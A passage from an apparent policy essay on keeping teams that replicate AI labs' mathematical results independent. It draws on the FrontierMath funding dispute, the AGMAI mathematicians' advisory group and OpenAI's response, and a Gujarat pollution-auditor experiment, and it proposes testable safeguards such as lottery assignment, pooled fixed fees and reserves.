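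Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million for safety research. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it at first, but Meridian closed in 2025 and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over. A fund for replication teams should have rules for replacing its administrator if it closes, and those rules should exclude the labs and their industry bodies from the role.

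A sensible funding arrangement would probably resemble that of the Health Effects Institute. A government grant would cover about half the budget, and compulsory or long-term contributions from several AI labs would cover the rest.

### How a team could lose its independence

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how much a funding arrangement can damage trust. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned the problems from mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

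Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians writing the problems about it. Six of those mathematicians told Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, that they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

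In its defence, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that it was holding some back for independent tests. Writing such problems is expensive, and a company that pays for them can reasonably expect to use them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That doesn't refute OpenAI's original score of 25%, because OpenAI may have used a different version and more computing power. But outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word for the original score, which an independent benchmark should have made unnecessary.

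The funding caused part of this problem, but the confidentiality clause made it much worse. If Epoch had announced the funding in November 2024, mathematicians could have considered it before contributing, and readers could have discounted the score from the start. So a replication team should refuse any agreement that hides who pays it or what the payer can see.

A lab can also gain influence by controlling access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. A team that needs an unreleased model or its logs has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab even if the lab never makes a threat, because the lab can invite another team next time. The team can limit this influence by publishing a list of what each lab refused to share.

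The prospect of a future job can also bias a checker. A cancer biologist may go easy on a company she hopes will hire her, even if nobody there has spoken to her. Harvard CMSA's report on the October summit recommends internships and joint appointments that would create "a more porous boundary" between universities and other sectors. These may be good for students, but they would also leave a checking team with fewer experts who have no ties to an AI lab.

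Finally, a team can come to depend on a lab's tools. If it checks OpenAI's findings with OpenAI's models, the company can raise its prices or close the team's account in the middle of a dispute. The team also reveals its plans whenever it types them into the company's chatbot. Tristan Buckmaster says it is still unclear whether mathematicians who used such models gave away, without knowing it, information that helped the AI reach the Navier–Stokes solution first, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. OpenAI denies using his prompts, but a replication team shouldn't have to rely on a denial. It could keep its plans and drafts on its own machines and run an open-weight model there, which anyone can download. Eight rented chips would cost about $175,000 a year at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The model would probably be weaker than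 the labs' best ones, but the team could still use those for material that is already public.

### The mathematicians' advisory group

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is the most prominent recent attempt to work with an AI lab without belonging to it. OpenAI consulted the group before the October release. AGMAI gives advice and doesn't check findings, but a replication team would face many of the same pressures.

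On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, at least 25 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objected to companies using famous open problems as benchmarks. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board of its own. They declined and formed the group independently, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who joined, told the newspaper that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI".

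AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more cooperative process, in which the mathematicians chose independence "in agreement with OpenAI" and then invited others to join. The two accounts are compatible, but outsiders could easily have been unsure whose group it was. InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that some mathematicians, including one of the group's members, called its formation confusing.

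AGMAI's nine unpaid members include the physicist Edward Witten and the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group and provides technical, legal and communications support. The group offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics and publishes its recommendations on its website, but it has no power over any company's decisions.

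OpenAI and AGMAI describe the group's job differently. OpenAI's 21 September announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the group as guiding the "review and communication" of new results. AGMAI's statement of purpose mentions advice on presenting and releasing results but doesn't commit the group to reviewing them. A reader of OpenAI's version might therefore think that nine famous mathematicians had checked the proofs.

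Unpaid members have no salary to lose by offending OpenAI, so the company has one less way to influence them. But volunteers with full-time jobs don't have time to examine hundreds of manuscripts, and only people with secure jobs can afford to do much unpaid work. Unpaid membership suits a small advisory group much better than a replication team.

### What the group recommended

AGMAI published its advice on 29 September, after more than 600 people answered its request for comments. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group fears a two-tier system in which the labs get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians lose touch with their own subject.

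Rai reports that OpenAI had said the group wouldn't advise it on how quickly to advance its internal research. The group's opening request to stop part of that research comes very close to such advice, so it is good evidence that the members felt free to say things OpenAI wouldn't like.

The remaining advice is for labs that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, they should submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as with any other paper. If nobody understands it yet, the lab should first search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper. The lab should also formalise the proof where possible, say clearly how much of it a computer has checked, and put the result in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls and that records every later change.

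For each result, AGMAI wants the lab to publish the name of the model, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. When a lab releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.

These disclosures would give a replication team many of the files it needs, but a summary of the model's reasoning might leave out the part that shows where an idea came from.

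AGMAI also says that labs should pay for efforts to understand their results. It wants existing non-profits with established procedures for awarding grants to decide who gets the money. Neither the labs nor AGMAI would have any say. This is a good rule for replication teams too, since a lab can't reward a friendly checker if it doesn't choose the recipients. The rule also keeps AGMAI's members from gaining power by advising that labs spend more.

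The rule lets the lab decide how much to give and when to stop. AGMAI says the amount should depend on how important and complex the results are, but a lab could claim a result was simple and pay very little. A replication fund would be safer if each lab had to contribute according to a formula, such as a fixed share of its revenue, and commit the money several years ahead.

The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) liked the advice, singling out the request to stop and the argument that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. Equal access would also weaken a lab's influence over its checkers, because the lab couldn't reward agreeable ones with early access.

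### The critics and Hairer's reply

Some mathematicians thought advising AI companies was a waste of effort. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on a blog post by Hairer, wrote that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had been interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports doubts about whether OpenAI would follow the advice of its group of mathematicians or use the group as a public relations shield.

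There was already some reason to doubt it. In August 2026 OpenAI had invited about 40 mathematicians to discuss how it should publish its results. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University recalls that they urged the company to release papers explaining the work, not just blog posts or tweets. She thinks OpenAI didn't follow this advice, according to *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*.

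The harshest criticism came after the October release, from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a US-based organisation that asks its reported 752 members to pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's advice, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Hairer (2026) had answered some of these objections two weeks earlier in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He concedes that the nine members aren't representative of mathematicians, that companies can ignore them, and that it would be "very naïve" to expect no spin. But he argues that mathematicians who refuse to explain how a company could do better can't then complain about its behaviour, and that refusing would have let OpenAI portray them as luddites. He had also signed the open letter calling on AI companies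 to address these problems, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down a chance to talk to one.

Hairer adds that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements", which he doesn't spell out. These may be harmless, but Epoch's experience suggests that a group in this position should publish the terms.

The advice gave outsiders a written standard for judging OpenAI, which they didn't have before. But OpenAI could mention the group in its announcement without following the group's main request, and many readers would see only that it had consulted independent experts. AGMAI could reduce this problem by publishing its own scorecard after each release.

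### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI said that it had "drawn on" AGMAI's advice for the October release. It followed some of the recommendations in part and put others off:

| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Continued, and said it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
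| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Summarise the reasoning and estimate the cost of each result | Published ten summaries and estimates of computing use |
| Say how many similar problems the models failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Search the literature and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
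| Formalise proofs where possible | Published Lean proofs for some results and promised more |
| Pay for human understanding, with non-profits choosing the recipients | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI mostly took the steps that wouldn't have delayed the release. A company spokesperson told Retraction Watch that it had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg. AGMAI responded mildly. In a statement that evening, it called the release the beginning of the process of understanding the work, not the end, ČT24 reported.

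Later in October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation promised mathematicians $15 million. This is closer to what AGMAI recommended, because the foundation is an existing non-profit, but it fits the recommendation only if the companies have no say in who gets the money.

OpenAI didn't become much more open afterwards. On 26 October it announced three more results and released the AI's output for two of them, but it withheld the third, the 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory. At a meeting in London three days later, mathematicians complained that AI labs weren't keeping their promises to be more transparent, according to Hindustan Times. AGMAI had shown that its members could speak freely, but nobody could make a company act on their criticism.

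### An experiment with factory auditors

Better evidence on how to pay checkers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the usual cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all of them.

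Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left about half under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
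- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors also reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than under the old system. The factories then reduced their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

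Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The auditors' incentives therefore seem to have mattered more than their character.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings do little good if a factory can keep rehiring a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A replication fund that copied only the central pool might not get the same results.

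Random assignment would be harder with AI-generated findings. Any certified auditor could measure a factory's waste water, but perhaps only five people in the world could judge a particular proof, and a lab could guess who they were. The team could still choose at random from qualified people without conflicts of interest, and add someone from a neighbouring field.

A central pool would be easy to adapt to AI labs. Labs would pay into the fund before anyone knew which findings the team would pick, and checkers would earn the same whatever they concluded. The fee would have to cover a thorough job, or checkers would cut corners, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

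Repeat checks would also work, but the team should be careful about rewarding checkers for agreeing with them. A second visit to a factory can measure its true emissions fairly well, but two experts who agree about a proof may both be wrong, and a bonus for agreement gives them a reason to avoid unusual objections. It would be better to base the bonus on finding errors the organisers planted, because the organisers know the right answers.

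The most important difference is that Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity, while nobody can do anything similar to an AI lab that publishes a false theorem. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the factories expected the regulator to act on them. A replication team would have to rely on journals, investors, hospitals and other users of the findings to act on its reports, and they may not.

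### Safeguards that outsiders could test

A team's rules on independence should be specific enough for a journalist or a suspicious AI lab to see whether it has broken them, because outsiders can't check a promise to be independent. The table below gives rough costs for a hypothetical team that already spends $5 million a year, including $3 million on checks.

| Question | Rule | How to test it | Extra cost |
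|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns cases? | A public lottery picks the findings and the checkers | Rerun the draw | $60,000 a year for a half-time administrator |
| Who pays? | A non-profit pays fixed fees, and no company supplies more than 30% of the budget | Read the accounts | $500,000 a year for administration, plus a $3 million reserve |
| Who checks the checkers? | A second group repeats a random fifth of the checks | Compare the verdicts | $600,000 a year |
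| Who may block publication? | Nobody | Compare the published report with a sealed draft | A $500,000 reserve for legal costs |
| How long must staff wait before joining a lab whose work they judged? | One year, on full pay | Read a public list of former staff and their new jobs | $400,000 a year if two people leave |

The yearly costs come to $1.56 million, or 31% on top of the original budget, and the reserves add a one-off $3.5 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates from a real team. The administration figure assumes that the non-profit charges 10%, and the cost of waiting assumes salaries of $200,000.

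For the lottery, the team would publish a numbered list of findings and eligible checkers, then select from it using a random number from a source it doesn't control, such as a state lottery draw on a date announced beforehand. Anyone could then confirm the selection. If the team wants to favor the most consequential findings, it should publish each finding's chance of selection before the draw. A separate person should decide who has a conflict of interest, because whoever excludes checkers could influence the verdict without tampering with the lottery.

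A reserve protects the team from a funder that threatens to leave. If a company that supplies 30% of a $5 million annual budget stops paying, the team loses $1.5 million a year. A $3 million reserve would cover that loss for two years while the team looks for another funder. The company would know this, so its threat would put less pressure on the team.

The publication rule needs a safeguard against hidden pressure. Before the producer reads a draft, the team could deposit a dated copy with an independent archive, which would release it after a fixed period. If the final report is much more favorable than the draft, readers can ask why. Sometimes there will be a good reason, such as a mistake the producer pointed out. A few findings may contain dangerous details, such as how to make a virus more infectious. An outside panel could remove those details, but it shouldn't be able to change or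 delay the verdict.

This safeguard has a drawback that the table leaves out. Some labs will refuse to share files with a team they can't stop from reporting what it finds, so the team would have to give more verdicts of "untested". That is still better than seeing all the files and being unable to report the findings.

The waiting period is the weakest of the five rules. It is expensive, it may put off good applicants, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, won't enforce most contracts that stop people from changing jobs. Keeping leavers on the payroll for the year gives them a reason to wait, but they could still resign. US accounting law restricts the audit firm instead. If a company hires someone from its audit firm into a top financial post, the firm generally can't audit that company for a year after that person last worked on its audit. This rule would backfire for replication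 teams, because an AI lab could get rid of an unwelcome team by hiring one of its members.

A cheaper alternative is to have a second group recheck a departing team member's recent verdicts on her new employer's findings. If she judged ten findings in her last two years and the second group reaches the same verdicts, her move needn't worry anyone. If it finds that she passed three bad ones, readers should know. The rule would also discourage team members from going easy on a lab they might later join.

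A team that couldn't afford all five rules should start with the lottery, fixed fees and the ban on vetoes. The lottery is the cheapest of the five, and both it and the fixed fees resemble changes that worked in Gujarat. The team could build up reserves for the other two rules over several years, but it should add the repeat checks as soon as it can, since Duflo and colleagues considered monitoring essential to the other changes.

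### A team that needs to find faults

A team can be independent of the lab it is checking and still have a stake in the result. If Anthropic had paid for an investigation into OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI would have dismissed any criticism as a competitor's attack. It would have had a reasonable argument, because Anthropic employs one of the people who accuse OpenAI of using their work.

A common fund only partly solves this problem. If five labs each pay a fifth, a report that damages one lab will please the other four, which compete with it. But all five want people to trust AI-generated science, so they might favour a team that occasionally exposes a competitor but rarely finds problems across the field. This is another reason for a government or foundation to provide about half of the money.

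Staff could also profit by betting against a listed AI company's shares before publishing a damaging report, which could lower the price. Geo News reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was moving towards a stock market listing and that people expected OpenAI to follow. A replication team should ban its staff and their households from trading shares in AI companies, and publish its reports when the markets are closed.

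Donors can create the same pressure without meaning to. Refuting a famous discovery gets a team into the newspapers, while confirming 40 findings in a row makes it look unnecessary. A team that fears for its next grant may start to treat small problems as serious ones. Funders should therefore judge teams by how well they catch seeded errors and confirm sound findings, not by how many claims they refute.

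People who have pledged never to work with AI companies are unlikely to let one buy their support, but a team made up only of such people would repeat the mistake of Team B, whose members were chosen because they already shared a view.

A team can test whether its checkers are biased against particular companies. Its examiner could take 200 short passages from sound findings, randomly label half as the work of one AI lab and half as the work of another, and ask checkers to look for errors. If they wrongly reject 5 of the first 100 and 20 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The team should publish the result and, where it can, hide the lab's name from its checkers. It can't hide the name for a famous result such as the Navier–Stokes proof, so it should choose the checkers for those cases with extra care.
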